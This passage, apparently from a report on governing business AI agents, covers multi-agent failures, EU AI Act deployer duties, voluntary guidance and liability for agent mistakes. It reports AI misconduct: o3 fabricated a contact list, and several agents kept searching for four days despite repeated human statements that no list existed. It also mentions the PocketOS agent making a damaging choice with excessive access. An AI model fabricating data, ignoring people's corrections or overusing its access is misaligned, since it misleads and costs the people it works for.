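Even with perfect logs, it can be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one agent, because sometimes no single step was the mistake. Suppose a sales agent forecasts demand for 100 chairs and adds 20 per cent to be safe. A planning agent adds another 20 per cent for late deliveries, and a purchasing agent adds 20 per cent to cover damage. The company buys 173 chairs, even though each margin was defensible. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend assigning responsibility to roles in advance, so that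 the head of purchasing, for example, answers for the size of orders however the agents arrived at it.

An incident in the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, shows why a company needs to test agents together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. A Claude agent looking for the list created an empty file with a similar name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Testing each agent alone might have caught o3's invention, but it would not have shown how a shared file could keep the agents believing it.

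Using agents built on a mix of models from several companies didn't prevent the problem. Recording who created each shared file, and on what evidence, would probably have helped, because the agents could then have seen that one of them had made the file.

Reid and colleagues particularly emphasise structured handoffs, in which agents pass each other forms with required fields instead of free text. In their hypothetical example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot's message to a booking agent leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form, the two empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details.

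Reid and colleagues present the framework as a catalogue of options for each company to choose from. They draw on research and conversations with companies, but they don't test whether these controls reduce failures. They also found that companies still rarely connect agents across departments deliberately, so many of the controls are for systems most companies haven't built yet. A company with a few separate agents would gain most from the simplest controls, such as named owners, complete logs and separate identities.

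### What EU law requires, and when

The Australian framework is government-funded but not binding. The EU's AI Act is law, but its duties depend on what a company uses AI for. Among permitted uses, the ones it classes as high-risk face the strictest rules. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include sorting job applicants' CVs, managing workers, and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. So a recruitment agent would probably be high-risk, while an agent that compares invoices with orders probably would not.

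An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates in force now, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as informing people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content, for providers whose systems were on the market before August |
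| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Companies with customer-service agents should therefore already be looking at the transparency rules. The rules for high-risk systems were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament has since updated this timeline.

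When the rules do apply, a company that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer") will have its own duties, whatever the vendor does. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the company with the recruitment agent will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to pose a risk
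- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work
- tell applicants that it is using the system on them

The requirement to keep logs for six months could be hard to meet for companies that rent their agents, because the vendor may hold the logs. If a manager routinely deletes Claude Managed Agents sessions after a month, for instance, the company will break the rule. If the vendor deletes logs that the customer can't access, it is less clear whether they were under the customer's control, so the contract should say who keeps them and for how long.

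*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists what a company should be able to show: who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what makes them intervene, where they refer problems, and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. Article 26 of the Act doesn't set a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could meet all these requirements and still have reviewers who miss half the mistakes, as people in the experiments on review often did.

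A company that builds its own recruitment agent may have further duties. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. Agent-building tools are now simple enough that an HR department could become a provider without realising it.

High-risk systems already in use when the rules start are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A private company that starts using a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years. But agents change often, and it isn't obvious whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, so a cautious company would assume that it might.

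### Guidance that companies can choose to follow

Singapore's government launched guidance specifically for AI agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added case studies, as well as advice on agents from outside suppliers and on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

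In the United States, NIST's work on agent identity is also voluntary for private companies. Australia's cyber-security agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in 2026. Reid and colleagues recommend it as a source on governing single agents.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. A customer's contract may require a company to follow it, and a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care may consider what official guidance recommended. Private standards can work the same way. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires a log of everything the agents did in a task, so a company that promises a customer it will meet the standard has to keep that log.

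### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

A customer who loses money because of a company's agent will usually claim against the company. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The sum was about C$800, the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. Still, it would be strange if a company were responsible for what its chatbot told a customer but not for its agent wrongly refusing a refund.

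Whether the company can recover the money depends mostly on its contract with the vendor. Business-software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If a company pays $100,000 a year for its agents and one of them makes a mistake that costs $1.5 million, such a limit leaves the company with at least $1.4 million of the loss, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a small one probably has to accept the standard terms or buy insurance.

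Vendors can also face claims directly. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. Workday argued that the discrimination laws didn't cover it as a software vendor. The judge found that Workday could count as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, because the employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring decisions to its software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

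The argument for making the deployer liable is that the deployer chooses the task, the permissions and the reviewers, so it can often prevent harm most easily. Amazon followed this logic when it attributed the Kiro outage to an engineer setting up access wrongly. Liability would also give deployers a reason to stop giving agents more access than their tasks require.

The argument for making the vendor liable is that customers can't inspect or correct the model. A vendor can protect thousands of customers with one change, as Railway did when it added a delay before deletions. A vendor that never pays for its agents' mistakes has less reason to look for such changes. A contract that limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees may reflect its bargaining power more than its share of the blame.

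Dividing liability by control seems better than assigning it all to one side. The deployer would pay if it gave the agent a credential for the whole account or ignored a warning, and the vendor would pay if its harness ran an action the deployer had forbidden. The hardest cases are where both contributed, as at PocketOS, where an agent made a bad choice and had far too much access. Courts are used to dividing blame for accidents like this, but they need evidence of what each side did, and much of it may be in the vendor's logs.

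A 2024 EU directive on product liability makes it easier for people to claim compensation from software makers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury to people and damage to their private property or data. A company whose agent overpays a supplier can't use the directive to recover the money, so its main protection is still its contract with the agent's vendor.
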